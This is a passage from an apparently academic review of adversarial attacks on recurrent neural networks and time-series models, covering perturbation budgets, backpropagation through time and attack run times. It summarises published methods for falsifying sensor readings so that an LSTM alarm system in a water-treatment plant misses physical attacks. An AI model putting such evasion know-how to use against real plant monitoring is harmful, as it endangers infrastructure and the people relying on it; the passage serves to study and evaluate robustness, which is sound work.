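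The concealment figures also favour the attacker, because the attack used gradients from the same detector that scored it, and Sokerin and colleagues chose each attack's settings and stopping point by the combined score. A defender who kept the detector secret or used a different kind might catch more of these windows. The method also worked poorly with SimBA, an attack that tries random changes using only the model's output.

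### One reading, one perturbation

Attacks on windows usually treat each window as a separate input. In the accelerometer example, where a new 128-sample window starts every 64 samples, sample 100 is the 100th reading of the first window and the 36th of the second. PGD, run on each window separately, might add 0.05 g to that sample in the first window and subtract 0.05 g from it in the second. The accelerometer sends the sample only once, so both perturbations are possible only if the attacker can modify the windows after the software has cut them out of the stream.

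Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, turn this into a constraint. Let $v_t$ be the reading at time $t$ and $\delta_{i,l}$ the perturbation at position $l$ of the window that starts at time $i$. They require a single series of perturbations $p_t$ such that

$$\delta_{i,l} = p_{i+l-1} \quad \text{for every window}, \qquad |p_t| \le \varepsilon |v_t|.$$

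To find $p_t$, the attack computes the loss gradient for every window that contains time $t$, adds up the gradients for that reading, and takes a step in the direction of the sum's sign. Gradients with opposite signs partly cancel. The full version repeats this ten times and adds momentum, which carries part of each earlier direction into the next step.

The experiments tested forecasting models, which predict future values rather than labels. Each model read 96 past values and predicted the next 96, with a new window at every time step, so most readings appeared in 96 windows. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack raised the mean squared error of SegRNN, a recurrent forecaster, by 10.6% on data from electricity transformers, 14.8% on electricity consumption and 4.0% on road traffic. The best of eight existing attacks raised it by 6.6%, 8.6% and 0.3%, and PGD slightly reduced the error on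 road traffic.

Su and colleagues adapted the existing attacks by randomly choosing one of the conflicting perturbations for each reading. This is a weak adaptation because random choice breaks up whatever pattern the attack had produced. Averaging the perturbations might have preserved more of that pattern, so the gap may overstate the new method's advantage. The results still show that a consistent perturbation can harm a recurrent forecaster, though only modestly at this budget.

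With a proportional budget of 10%, the allowed change again depends on the measurement scale. A temperature of 20 °C can change by 2 degrees, but the same temperature written as 293 kelvin can change by 29. A reading of exactly zero can't change at all. For a person standing still, an accelerometer axis in line with gravity would have a budget of about 0.1 g and a horizontal axis almost none, although hacked firmware could alter both equally easily.

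A recurrent network in stateful deployment meets the consistency requirement automatically, because it reads each sample once. With overlapping windows, the attacker must enforce it. The last window that contains $v_t$ starts at time $t$, so its gradient depends on the next 95 readings and on the 96 values after those. The method of Su and colleagues needs these data, which a live attacker lacks, so it suits a stored series better than a stream.

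### Limits set by the plant and by other sensors

In industrial plants, how visible a change is can matter very little. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, study a scaled-down water-treatment plant with an LSTM-based alarm system. The LSTM predicts each sensor's next value, and the system raises an alarm when the accumulated difference between predictions and readings passes a threshold. The attacker interferes with the plant, for instance by draining a tank, and sends the alarm system false readings to hide this.

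The attacker can make the false readings as large as he likes. His budget is the number of sensors he has to take over, a form of the $L_0$ count in which each sensor counts once. But the readings have to agree with one another. If he freezes a level sensor at its last normal value, the alarm still goes off, because a constant level does not fit the flows and pump states from the other sensors.

Each false reading also becomes the target for the LSTM's next prediction, so the target moves whenever the attacker changes the data. Zizzo and colleagues found cases where a step along the correct gradient increased the alarm signal once they recomputed the target. They therefore used an optimiser that searches for a suitable length for each step.

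When the alarm system monitored 12 level and flow sensors, it detected 24 of 34 physical attacks. The false readings hid 23 of those 24 and required control of 2.87 sensors on average. When the system also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 signals, it detected 29 attacks, and the attacker hid 27 of them using 3.74 signals on average. In one attack that drained a tank, four sensors had triggered the alarm, and falsifying a single tank-level reading was enough to stop all four from triggering it. The LSTM used that level to predict the other readings, so a false level changed those predictions.

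A simpler replay attack shows how much the cross-checks contribute. The attacker replays normal readings recorded at the same time of day on an earlier date, so each falsified sensor looks normal by itself. With all 26 signals monitored, the attacker had to control 10.26 of them on average. When he could replay only the level and flow readings, the attack worked in only two cases, because the old readings did not match the current pump and valve states.

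The attacker in these experiments has the LSTM and a model of the plant that predicts everything except the random noise in the sensors. That noise caused all three failures, even though he aimed to stay 5% or 10% below the alarm threshold. His false readings go only to the alarm system and do not affect how the plant runs. Zizzo and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Kravchik and Shabtai, in which the attacker could not deceive the alarm system separately from the plant's controllers. The false data therefore had to evade detection and still carry out the physical attack. Kravchik and Shabtai found no effective way to do both, even for an attacker who knew the model and the future.

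Body-worn sensors constrain one another less strictly, but they measure the same movement. Kurniawan and colleagues let the attacker control only the ankle device, which supplies 9 of the 23 channels that an LSTM-based classifier uses to recognise twelve activities. A generator trained in advance computes the perturbation from the ankle readings alone. When the researchers trained it on true data from all three devices, more than half of the attempts succeeded even for the most difficult pair of activities.

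They then replaced the true chest and wrist data in the generator's training with estimates from a second network, which they trained on data from five other people and then from only three. The attack succeeded less often as the estimates got worse. With three people, most attempts to turn "raising the arms" into "walking" still succeeded, but most attempts to turn it into "jogging" failed. The "walking" decision depended mostly on the ankle readings, so the attacker needed to know little about the other devices.

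Kurniawan and colleagues also found that the altered signals did not resemble the activity that the classifier reported. An attack might be easy to detect if the ankle signal shows a movement no human could make while the wrist rises normally. The researchers suggest looking for such inconsistencies but did not test this. Their success rates therefore count every changed label, even if a simple comparison between devices would have exposed the attack.

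### Reported success without these limits

Many published attacks give the adversary more freedom than this. Kurniawan and colleagues list four earlier demonstrations on medical images, heart recordings and motion sensors, and in all four the attacker could read and change every input. Any further limit removes some allowed perturbations, so the strongest attack becomes weaker or stays the same. A success rate measured without the limit is therefore probably too high for a system that enforces it.

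A fair test also has to include the limit on perturbations in the attack's optimisation, because an attacker who knows the limit can plan for it. Discarding the published perturbations that break the limit and counting the rest does not give the true success rate. For example, iterative FGSM performs poorly against the detector of Sokerin and colleagues, but its combined score more than doubles when the detector is added to its objective.

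An image-style budget can also underestimate an attacker. If a chip reads one accelerometer and no program checks the values, the sensor's measuring range may be the only firm limit on the attacker's changes. A test that stops at 0.05 g then omits most of the changes an attacker could make with hacked firmware.

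## How a white-box attack differentiates a recurrent network

A white-box attacker with any budget uses the gradient of the loss to choose the direction in which to change each reading. Several papers claim that a recurrent network interferes with this calculation because its computation runs in a cycle. Working through the calculation is a useful first step in testing that claim.

### Unfolding the cycle

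Diagrams of recurrent networks usually show a hidden unit with an arrow leading back to itself. Taken literally, the unit's value would depend on itself, and the chain rule, which works back from a result to the quantities that produced it, would go round forever. But the arrow stands for a delay of one time step. The state $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$ and never on $h_t$. If we draw a separate copy of the cell for each time step, the loop becomes a chain:

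$$h_1 = f(h_0, x_1), \quad h_2 = f(h_1, x_2), \quad \dots, \quad h_T = f(h_{T-1}, x_T).$$

This is called unfolding, or unrolling. The *Backpropagation Through Time* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes the unfolded network as essentially a feed-forward network that repeats the same weights at every step. Unfolding does not change any value the network computes. For Kızılateş's accelerometer window, it gives a chain of 128 copies of one small cell, each with its own reading.

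### The backward pass

The attacker first runs the network forward and stores the values needed to compute the derivatives. In a plain tanh network the states are enough, because the slope of tanh at step $t$ is $1 - h_t^2$. A gated cell also requires the gate and candidate values. A FastGRNN with 16 units therefore requires 48 stored numbers per step, or about 25 kilobytes for the whole window at four bytes per number.

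Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the state $h_t$. If the network gives one label at the end of the window, $g_T$ comes directly from the readout. The attacker then works from step $T$ back to step 1, doing two things at each step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = B_t^\top g_t, \qquad g_{t-1} = A_t^\top g_t.$$

As before, $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state and the reading. The first equation gives the gradient for reading $t$, and the second carries the loss gradient one step further back. Every step multiplies a matrix by a vector. For the 16-unit state, this takes 256 multiplications, while multiplying two of the state matrices together would take 4,096.

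If the network gives an output at every step, the total loss is a sum $L = \sum_t \ell_t$, and each state affects the loss in two ways: through its own output and through the next state. The recursion gains a term:

$$g_t = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t} + A_{t+1}^\top g_{t+1}.$$

This is still one pass from the end of the window to the beginning. In an LSTM, the backward pass also carries a gradient for the memory cell.

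This procedure, called backpropagation through time, is also how engineers train these networks. Training adds up a gradient contribution from every step because the weights are used at every step. Each reading enters at only one step, so the attacker takes its gradient from that step. Both calculations use the same $g_t$, so anyone with software that can train the network can also compute the attack gradient.

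### Three steps by hand

Take a network with one unit, an input weight of 0.5 and a recurrent weight of 0.8:

$$h_t = \tanh(0.5\,x_t + 0.8\,h_{t-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The network reads three samples, 1.0, −0.4 and 0.2, and labels the window "moving" if $h_3$ is above 0 and "still" otherwise. The true label is "moving", with a target value of 1, and the loss is $L = \tfrac12 (h_3 - 1)^2$.

The forward pass gives $h_1 = \tanh(0.5) = 0.4621$, then $h_2 = \tanh(-0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4621) = 0.1681$ and $h_3 = \tanh(0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1681) = 0.2303$. The predicted label is "moving", which is correct.

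The backward pass starts with $g_3 = h_3 - 1 = -0.7697$. The slope at step 3 is $1 - 0.2303^2 = 0.9470$, so the gradient for the third reading is $0.5 \times 0.9470 \times (-0.7697) = -0.3645$. The gradient passed to the previous state is $g_2 = 0.8 \times 0.9470 \times (-0.7697) = -0.5831$. Repeating this for steps 2 and 1 completes the table.

| Step | Reading | State | Slope of tanh | Gradient for state | Gradient for reading |
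|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4621 | 0.7864 | −0.4533 | −0.1783 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.1681 | 0.9717 | −0.5831 | −0.2833 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2303 | 0.9470 | −0.7697 | −0.3645 |

We can check an entry by finite differences, changing one reading slightly and running the network again. Raising the first reading from 1.00 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 0.296248 to 0.294474. Dividing the change in loss by 0.01 gives −0.1774, close to the −0.1783 in the table. Raising the reading by 0.001 instead gives −0.1782. An attacker could estimate the whole gradient this way, but a window of 384 numbers would take 384 extra forward runs instead of one backward pass.

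All three gradients are negative, so FGSM raises the loss by lowering every reading by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the readings become 0.7, −0.7 and −0.1, the states become 0.3364, −0.0807 and −0.1141, and the label changes to "still". From the gradient, the expected rise in the loss is $0.3 \times (0.1783 + 0.2833 + 0.3645) = 0.248$. The actual rise is 0.324, because the loss is not linear in the readings. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the attack would have narrowly failed, leaving $h_3$ at 0.003.

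Now suppose the network has to output 1 at every step, and the loss adds up the squared errors of all three outputs in the same way. The gradient for the first reading goes from −0.178 to −0.644, because that reading now also affects the loss through the first and second outputs.

### One gradient or a whole Jacobian

The backward pass above started from a single number, the loss. Some attacks instead need to know how each reading affects each output separately. The table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues define it for a recurrent network as

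$$J[i,j] = \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i},$$

with one row for each input step and one column for each output step. In the three-step example, where the output is the state itself, it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.393 & 0.306 & 0.232 \\ 0 & 0.486 & 0.368 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.473 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros are there because a reading can't affect an earlier output. Multiplying the last column by $g_3 = -0.7697$ gives the three gradients in the table above.

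Each column takes one backward pass, starting from its output. If each output is one number, the full Jacobian for $T$ outputs takes $T$ passes. The pass for output $j$ goes back only $j$ steps, so for 128 samples the total is $128 \times 129 / 2 = 8{,}256$ backward steps, compared with 128 for the gradient of one loss. If the network gave a score for each of six activities at every sample, there would be 768 outputs and six times as much work.

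Papernot and colleagues use the Jacobian to change chosen outputs without changing the others. They look for readings with large values in the column for the output they want to change and small values in the other columns. To change only $h_3$ in the example, they would pick the third reading, which has no effect on the first two outputs. They tried this on a plain recurrent network, using ten-step synthetic sequences where each output depended strongly on an input one or two steps earlier. To change the outputs at steps 5 and 8, the attack's important changes were to the inputs at steps 4 and 6, which matches those delays. They show a single example and leave a quantitative evaluation to future work.

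Most attacks on sensor classifiers do not need the full Jacobian. An attacker who wants to change many labels at once can add up their losses and run one backward pass. He can also add a penalty for changing the outputs he wants to protect, and one pass is still enough because the sum is a single number. For a network that gives one label per window, the Jacobian is also much smaller, with one column per class, so the six activities take six backward passes however long the window is.

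Standard software computes the vector-Jacobian product that an attack usually needs. NVIDIA's *cudnn_adv Library* documents a routine in cuDNN, its library of neural-network functions for graphics processors, that computes "exact, first-order derivatives of the RNN model with respect to its inputs". The caller supplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and the routine multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian without returning the Jacobian. The preceding forward pass has to run in training mode because the library otherwise doesn't store the intermediate values that the backward pass uses.

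### Do cycles prevent differentiation?

The claim that cycles in a recurrent network "prevent computing gradients directly by applying the chain rule" goes back to Papernot and colleagues in 2016. They raised this as a problem that earlier work had left open, and solved it by unfolding the network. They wrote that FGSM still applies to a network with recurrent connections as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. They also pointed out that Goodfellow and colleagues had already used FGSM on a type of Boltzmann machine with recurrent connections.

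Wang and colleagues cite that paper for a stronger claim. In the abstract of *TSFool*, they say that the cyclical computation of a recurrent network "prevents direct model differentiation", and in the introduction they drop the word "direct". They later acknowledge that unfolding makes the network differentiable, but doubt that it is efficient enough for long series. They also say that a recurrent network's "full gradient information" is not directly available, a phrase that does not distinguish the gradient of one loss from the full Jacobian. Their LSTMs give one label per window, so a gradient attack never needs a Jacobian with a column for every time step.

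Their own experiments contradict the strong version of the claim. They used a public library to run six white-box attacks on LSTM classifiers: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool (which steps towards the nearest class boundary), JSMA (which uses the Jacobian to choose which readings to change) and Auto-Attack (which combines several attacks). All six use gradients, and on average they succeeded on 70% to 84% of the windows.

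Those averages may understate how well the gradients worked. On three of the two-class datasets, DeepFool's success rate equals the LSTM's accuracy on clean data to two decimal places (73.19%, 74.00% and 96.50%). This would happen if DeepFool changed every prediction and Wang and colleagues counted a window as a success when its final label was wrong. The windows the LSTM had classified correctly would become successes, and those it had misclassified would become correct and count as failures. The perturbations were often large, so these results are weak evidence about robustness to small ones. But DeepFool could hardly have changed every prediction without usable gradients.

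Wang and colleagues reply in an appendix that recurrence makes it hard for the standard attacks to get the information they need, even with full access to the model. In their results, several of these attacks perform worse than TSFool on success rate and concealment. This does not show that the attacks lack information, because an attack can perform worse even with exact gradients. FGSM, for example, moves every reading by the full perturbation budget.

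Later work mostly treats recurrent models as ordinary targets for gradient attacks. Sokerin and colleagues, whose four models include a recurrent classifier, call iterative FGSM and PGD "readily adaptable to time series". Baronov and colleagues doubt that attackers often have full access to the model. They also object that differentiation tends to be slow and that iterative attacks repeat it at every step.

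*Backpropagation Through Time* describes the full calculation as very slow and almost never used in practice, but it is discussing training on text sequences of more than a thousand steps, so it gives little support to Wang and colleagues. The usual remedy there is truncation, which stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. This gives only an approximate gradient for the weights, because it leaves out part of the sum. For an attacker with one loss at the end of the window, truncation leaves the gradients of the most recent readings exact and gives no gradient for the earlier ones. If he stopped after two steps in the example above, he would still get −0.2833 and −0.3645. FGSM would leave the first reading unchanged, but the attack would still succeed, with $h_3$ at −0.034.

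A recurrent network with a differentiable loss and continuous inputs has an exact gradient, but computing it takes memory and time. The attacker has to store values for every step and work through the steps in order, and an iterative attack repeats this for each new perturbation. On a live stream, how long this takes matters too.

### Discrete inputs

The requirement that inputs be continuous was an obstacle when Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network represents each of 10,000 dictionary words as 128 numbers. The gradient with respect to those numbers exists, but moving them slightly along it almost never produces another word. They therefore replaced a word with the dictionary word whose difference from the original best matched the signs of the gradient, and repeated this for further words until the label changed. On average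 they replaced about 9 of the 71 words in a review, and they succeeded on all 2,000 reviews in the training set.

Accelerometer and voltage readings are also strictly discrete, because the sensor rounds them to a fixed number of digits. This matters little if the rounding step is much smaller than the perturbation budget. The attacker can compute the perturbation as if the readings were continuous and then round the result.

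A pump that is either on or off is a harder case because the derivative describes the effect of a small change, such as from 0 to 0.01, but the attacker can only switch the pump from 0 to 1. As in the dictionary search, he can use the gradient to decide which switches to try first, but he must run the network to find out the effect of each one. An attacker on the water plant that Zizzo and colleagues studied would face both pumps and continuous readings.

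### Preprocessing between the sensor and the network

Many systems process the signal before passing it to the network. If the processing is differentiable, as with subtracting an average, rescaling or applying a smoothing filter, the attacker can continue the backward pass through it to the raw signal.

Other operations don't pass a useful gradient back to the raw signal. Suppose a program counts how often the acceleration rises above 1.2 g and passes the count to the network. A slight change in the raw signal usually leaves the count unchanged, so the derivative is zero. When a peak rises from 1.199 g to 1.201 g, the count jumps by one, and the derivative is undefined at the jump. The attacker may learn from the network's own gradient that a higher count would change the label, but can't use ordinary backpropagation to find out how to raise it. The same problem arises when a program detects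 heartbeats and cuts the recording into pieces around them, because a small change to the signal can move a cut.

An attacker can get around this by differentiating a substitute. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) deals with classical classifiers that are non-differentiable. The method trains a neural network, called the student, to imitate the classifier's predictions, and uses the student's gradients to guide a second network that generates the perturbations. An attacker could likewise train a smooth model of the preprocessing and connect it to the real recurrent network. The gradients would be exact only for this approximate system, so the attacker would have to check each perturbation on the real one.

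### An unknown starting state

To run the backward pass, the attacker also needs the states from the forward pass. If the program resets the state to zero before each window, the attacker knows the initial state as long as he knows when each window begins. In stateful deployment, the state depends on everything the network has read since it was switched on, so an attacker who takes over the sensor mid-stream may have all the weights and still not know the current state. Software may not warn him that the state is missing. The NVIDIA library, for example, uses zero if the caller gives no initial state.

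Suppose the attacker assumes $h_0 = 0$ in the three-step network, but the true value is 0.9. He computes the same perturbation as before and expects $h_3$ to fall to −0.114. In the real network, $h_3$ falls from 0.423 to 0.168, and the label stays "moving". He moved every reading in the right direction, but not far enough to change the label. In a network with many units, a wrong state can also change the signs of the gradients.

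Before the attack, the attacker can often recover the network's state by running a copy from zero on the clean readings until the effect of the wrong starting state fades. In the three-step network, each step reduces the error to at most 0.8 of its previous size, so an initial error of 0.9 is no more than about 0.01 after 20 readings. The error takes longer to fade in a network with a longer memory, and if the network has two stable resting states, the copy may never converge to the right one.

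Once the attack begins, the attacker's copy of the network has to read the altered samples, because the real network receives those. Deka and colleagues point out that in their step-by-step attack, each perturbation depends on the earlier ones through the network's state. If the attacker missed a sample or delivered a perturbation too late, the copy would no longer match the real network, and the attacker would have to wait for that error to fade as well.

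## Where the time goes in white-box attack generation

An attacker on a live stream must have each perturbation ready before the reading it alters has passed. Whether that is possible depends on how many times the attacker has to run the network, how long each run takes, and how much of the work can be done in parallel.

### A cost model

Let $c_f$ be the time for one forward step of the recurrent cell and $c_b$ the time for one backward step. One gradient for a window of $T$ readings needs a forward pass and a backward pass. An attack with $K$ iterations and $R$ random starting points, run on $N$ windows, therefore takes

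$$N \times R \times K \times T\,(c_f + c_b)$$

if the computer does one thing at a time. For FGSM, $K$ and $R$ are both 1. Adversarial training, which attacks the model again for every batch of training data, multiplies the cost of training in the same way.

Attacking Kızılateş's accelerometer network takes little computation. The network has 16 units, inputs from three sensor axes and full weight matrices, so each forward or backward time step takes about 300 multiplications. One gradient for a 128-sample window takes about 78,000, and PGD with 100 iterations takes about 7.8 million. A 3.6 GHz desktop processor that completed one multiplication per cycle would finish in about 2 milliseconds.

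The same attack would be very slow on the device itself. The faster of Kızılateş's two chips needs 9.21 milliseconds per update, or 1.18 seconds for a forward pass over the window. If a backward step took as long as a forward one, a gradient would take about 2.4 seconds, and PGD with 100 iterations about four minutes. An attacker who has hacked a sensor's firmware and has only the sensor's processor might face this delay. If he can send the readings to a laptop and get the perturbations back in time, computation is no longer the main obstacle.

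Baronov and colleagues object to iterative attacks mainly because of the factor $K$. They add that computing time grows even faster when the model is large, the perturbation has to satisfy extra constraints, or the attacker needs many candidates to find a good one.

### Total work and sequential depth

The formula counts total work, but a computer with many processors can do some of that work at the same time. The sequential depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before, then limits how fast it can finish.

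Attacking more windows or using more restarts adds computation, but these runs can happen in parallel because none needs another's result. PGD iterations must run in sequence because each starts where the last one ended. The time steps in a recurrent network must also run in sequence. Counting the forward and backward passes, PGD with 100 iterations on 128 readings therefore takes 2 × 128 × 100 = 25,600 sequential cell steps, however many processors the attacker has.

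In a convolutional network, the first layer's output at sample 60 might be a weighted sum of samples 56 to 60. All five readings are in memory from the start, so the computer can calculate the outputs for all 128 positions at once. The layers still have to run in order, so with five layers, the same attack has a depth of 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000 layer steps. The 100 iterations are also sequential, so PGD is still much slower than FGSM on this network.

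A recurrent network can't compute state 60 until it has state 59. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, points out that a long chain of steps that each need little computation leaves most of a graphics processor idle, since a modern one has about 10,000 cores. The 16-unit cell needs only about 300 multiplications per step.

Memory also grows with $T$, because the backward pass uses values from every forward step. One accelerometer window needs 25 kilobytes. Computing the gradient for an hour of unbroken stream in stateful deployment needs about 35 megabytes, which fits on a desktop but not on a small sensor. Running several restarts in parallel multiplies the memory by the number of restarts.

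### Measured run times

Wang and colleagues timed their benchmark attacks on LSTM classifiers, using a desktop computer with a six-core 3.6 GHz processor. All the attacks in the table below come from a public library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and ran with its default settings. Each time is an average over ten single-channel datasets, leaving out the fastest and slowest for that attack. The iteration counts are the defaults that Wang and colleagues list.

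| Attack | Uses gradients | Default iterations | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | 1 | 0.0018 |
| DeepFool | Yes | Up to 100 | 0.0276 |
| PGD | Yes | 100 | 0.1327 |
| JSMA | Yes | Not listed | 1.0287 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | 10 | 3.2016 |
| Boundary Attack | No | Not listed | 9.0399 |
| HopSkipJump | No | 50 | 12.3068 |

PGD took 74 times as long as FGSM, almost entirely because it ran 100 iterations. Each iteration took about 1.3 milliseconds, slightly less than a whole FGSM attack.

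The Carlini-Wagner attack seems not to fit this pattern, probably because its default of ten iterations counts only those within one round of optimisation. The attack may need several rounds, one for each value of its constant $c$ that it tries. If it ran only ten iterations in 3.2 seconds, each would take 320 milliseconds, about 240 times as long as a PGD iteration.

JSMA keeps changing readings until the label flips, so the number of iterations depends on the data. It took 0.014 seconds per series on one set of bone outlines, where its changes came to about 1% of the data's range, and 11.6 seconds per series on a set of artificial curves, where they came to 53%.

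Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are black-box attacks that use no gradients. They search along the boundary between two classes by repeatedly querying the model for its label. On average, they took 68 and 93 times as long as PGD. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) notes that attacks based on random search typically call the model hundreds or thousands of times. Searching this way avoids backward passes but needs so many more forward passes that it takes longer overall.

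Each successful TSFool search produces a batch of noisy copies, and the reported average of 0.023 seconds per series counts every copy separately. By that average, TSFool is faster than every gradient attack except FGSM. On all eleven datasets that Wang and colleagues tested, the number of altered series is a multiple of 20. If each search yielded 20 copies, one search took about half a second, longer than one PGD attack.

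### Is unfolding slow?

Wang and colleagues cite three papers to support their doubts about the efficiency of unfolding. *Skip RNN* (2018) is about learning to skip state updates, *Low Latency RNN Inference with Cellular Batching* (2018) is about serving predictions quickly, and *Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) is about comparing network designs. None of the titles mentions attacks. Slow sequential computation in ordinary use would affect an attacker too, but the time the attacks themselves take is better evidence.

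Wang and colleagues' timings provide that evidence. The series in these public datasets have fixed lengths, so we can compare the timings for a short, a medium and a long series.

| Dataset | Readings per series | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian power demand | 24 | 0.0003 s | 0.018 s | 1.05 s | 1.93 s |
| Artificial curves | 128 | 0.0024 s | 0.170 s | 3.98 s | 16.4 s |
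| Two-channel heart recordings | 640 | 0.0127 s | 0.941 s | 13.3 s | 78.3 s |

When the series length increases fivefold, from 128 to 640 readings, FGSM takes 5.3 times as long and PGD 5.5 times as long, as the cost model predicts. The increase from 24 to 128 readings is steeper, with PGD taking almost ten times as long for 5.3 times the length. Boundary Attack, which is not in the table, took 0.66 seconds on the shortest series and 418 seconds on the longest.

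Factors other than series length also affect attack time. On one set of bone outlines with 80 readings per series, PGD took 0.217 seconds, about twice as long as on another set with the same length. Each dataset had its own LSTM, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap. These figures don't suggest that unfolding becomes impractical at a few hundred steps, since computing the gradient for a 640-step series took less than 13 milliseconds.

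### The 20-millisecond clock

The artificial curves have 128 readings, the same number as Kızılateş's accelerometer window. If attacks took as long on his network as on that LSTM, FGSM would need 2.4 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between readings. Eight more readings would arrive while PGD was running, and the Carlini-Wagner attack would take longer than the 2.56-second window.

An attacker could run fewer PGD iterations. At 1.7 milliseconds each, 11 iterations fit between two readings. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on image classifiers levelled off after a few steps, so stopping early might weaken the attack only slightly. That would have to be tested on the target recurrent network.

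The other option is to compute perturbations for several readings at once. If one run takes longer than the interval between readings, the attacker falls behind unless each run covers several future readings. Gong and colleagues describe this condition for a trained generator, but it applies to any method. A PGD run takes 170 milliseconds, so it would have to cover at least nine readings, and the attacker would be choosing perturbations for readings he hasn't seen yet.

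PGD would be fast enough for someone who only needs to keep up with the sensor on average. If a new window starts every 64 samples, an hour of signal contains about 2,800 windows. PGD would process them in about eight minutes, more than seven times as fast as the sensor produces them. The Carlini-Wagner attack would take about three hours and HopSkipJump nearly 13. Even these times are inconvenient but workable for a researcher who tests a model on stored data. On the live stream, PGD would still finish each window 170 milliseconds after the window's last reading had passed.

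The published averages also don't show how long an attacker waits for a single result. Wang and colleagues divided the total run time by the number of altered series. If the library processed several series together, as such libraries often do, a single series could take longer than this average. An attacker also can't tell from an average how often an attack will run late, which matters more on a live stream than the typical time.

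These timings come from one desktop processor running general-purpose software, so we can't infer from them how fast an attack would run on other equipment. A graphics processor would help most when processing many windows or restarts at once, and might not help at all with one small network and one window. Code written for a particular recurrent cell could run much faster than the general-purpose library, while an attack running on a hacked sensor could be much slower. The timings also exclude the delay in sending readings to the attacker's computer and perturbations back.

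### An hour for one recording

The best-known figure for a slow attack is about an hour per example on one graphics processor, reported by Carlini and Wagner (2018) in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They attacked DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser built from LSTMs. Given a recording and a phrase of their choice, they searched for a nearly inaudible change that would make DeepSpeech transcribe exactly that phrase, and they succeeded with every pair.

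DeepSpeech's preprocessing cuts each second of sound into 50 frames, so its recurrent part takes 50 steps per second, the same rate as Kızılateş's accelerometer. A five-second recording takes 250 sequential steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for up to 5,000 iterations, so its depth for such a recording is about 2.5 million cell steps. If it used all 5,000, each iteration took about 0.7 seconds. When they started from music instead of speech, they used 20,000 iterations.

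The task was also much harder than changing one activity label to another. Every character had to be right, and whenever the attack found a perturbation that worked, it lowered the permitted loudness and searched again until it could find no quieter one. An attacker who didn't mind a more audible disturbance could have stopped earlier.

Gong and colleagues quote the figure of one hour without mentioning that Carlini and Wagner could attack ten recordings at once on the same graphics processor. This cut the average time per recording to a few minutes, though they had to adjust each example individually afterwards. The ten attacks run side by side, each with its own chain of iterations, so the first result isn't ready after a few minutes. Batching therefore helps with preparing a collection of recordings, but not with producing a single perturbation quickly.

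Later work has tried to reduce the time in two ways. *FAAG* (2022), short for Fast Adversarial Audio Generation, aims to speed up the optimisation. *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (2020) puts the time for existing iterative audio attacks at seconds to hours. It replaces the optimisation with a trained generator that needs one forward pass.

### The cost of the software

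For a small network, much of the time can go into moving data and starting operations rather than into arithmetic. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much. It compares two implementations of the same calculation, running modified GRU and LSTM cells on a graphics processor over sequences of 512 elements. In the first, a general-purpose framework computed the derivatives and a specialised program did the rest. In the second, a single program did everything, which avoided storing intermediate results and starting many separate operations. The second was about 2.2 times as fast for the GRU and three times as fast for the LSTM.

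They also timed one central operation by itself and found that its run time hardly changed until the sequence reached about 2,000 elements, because reading from memory took most of the time. With that kind of software, a window of 128 readings would take about as long as one of 1,280.

NVIDIA's cuDNN library adds a smaller delay. It can compute gradients only after a forward pass in training mode, so the attacker can't save time by using the deployed model's inference mode. In some frameworks, training mode also turns on dropout, which randomly disables units. The attacker then has to turn dropout off separately, or each gradient will come from a slightly different network.

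### Ways to shorten the gradient calculation

Truncating the backward pass does not make the gradient less accurate if the attacker perturbs only the most recent readings. To perturb the last 16 of 128 readings, the attacker needs only 16 backward steps per iteration. The forward pass also gets shorter after the first iteration, because the first 112 readings stay the same and the attacker can store the state at step 112 and restart from there. Each later iteration takes 32 steps instead of 256, so PGD with 100 iterations takes about 3,300 steps instead of 25,600.

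Truncation prevents the attacker from changing the early readings. On a live stream this may not matter, because the network has already received them. With a stored recording, truncation rules out perturbations that might have worked.

**Checkpointing** saves memory but takes more time. The attacker stores only some of the states from the forward pass and recomputes the other values when the backward pass needs them. For the accelerometer window, he could store every 11th state and recompute one stretch of 11 steps at a time, which would cut memory from 25 kilobytes to about 3. This adds roughly one forward pass, so a gradient takes 384 steps instead of 256. The memory saved could make the attack possible on a microcontroller, but the extra steps make the attacker's deadline harder to meet.

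**Warm starts** reduce the number of iterations. When a new window overlaps the last one by half, the attacker already has a perturbation for the shared readings and can start PGD from it instead of from zero. In Bothe and colleagues' radio task, seven of the eight measurements in each window also appear in the previous one, so the attacker would have starting values for all but one measurement. The number of iterations saved depends on how much the best perturbation changes between windows. The shared readings also move to earlier positions in the new window, where the network may respond to them differently.

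None of these methods removes the dependency between time steps. The remaining possibility is to compute all the time steps together, which seems incompatible with a recurrent network because each step needs the result of the previous one.

### Linear recurrences in parallel

Suppose the state follows a linear rule, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, where the attacker knows every $A_t$ and $b_t$ in advance. Two steps in a row combine into one step of the same form:

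$$h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

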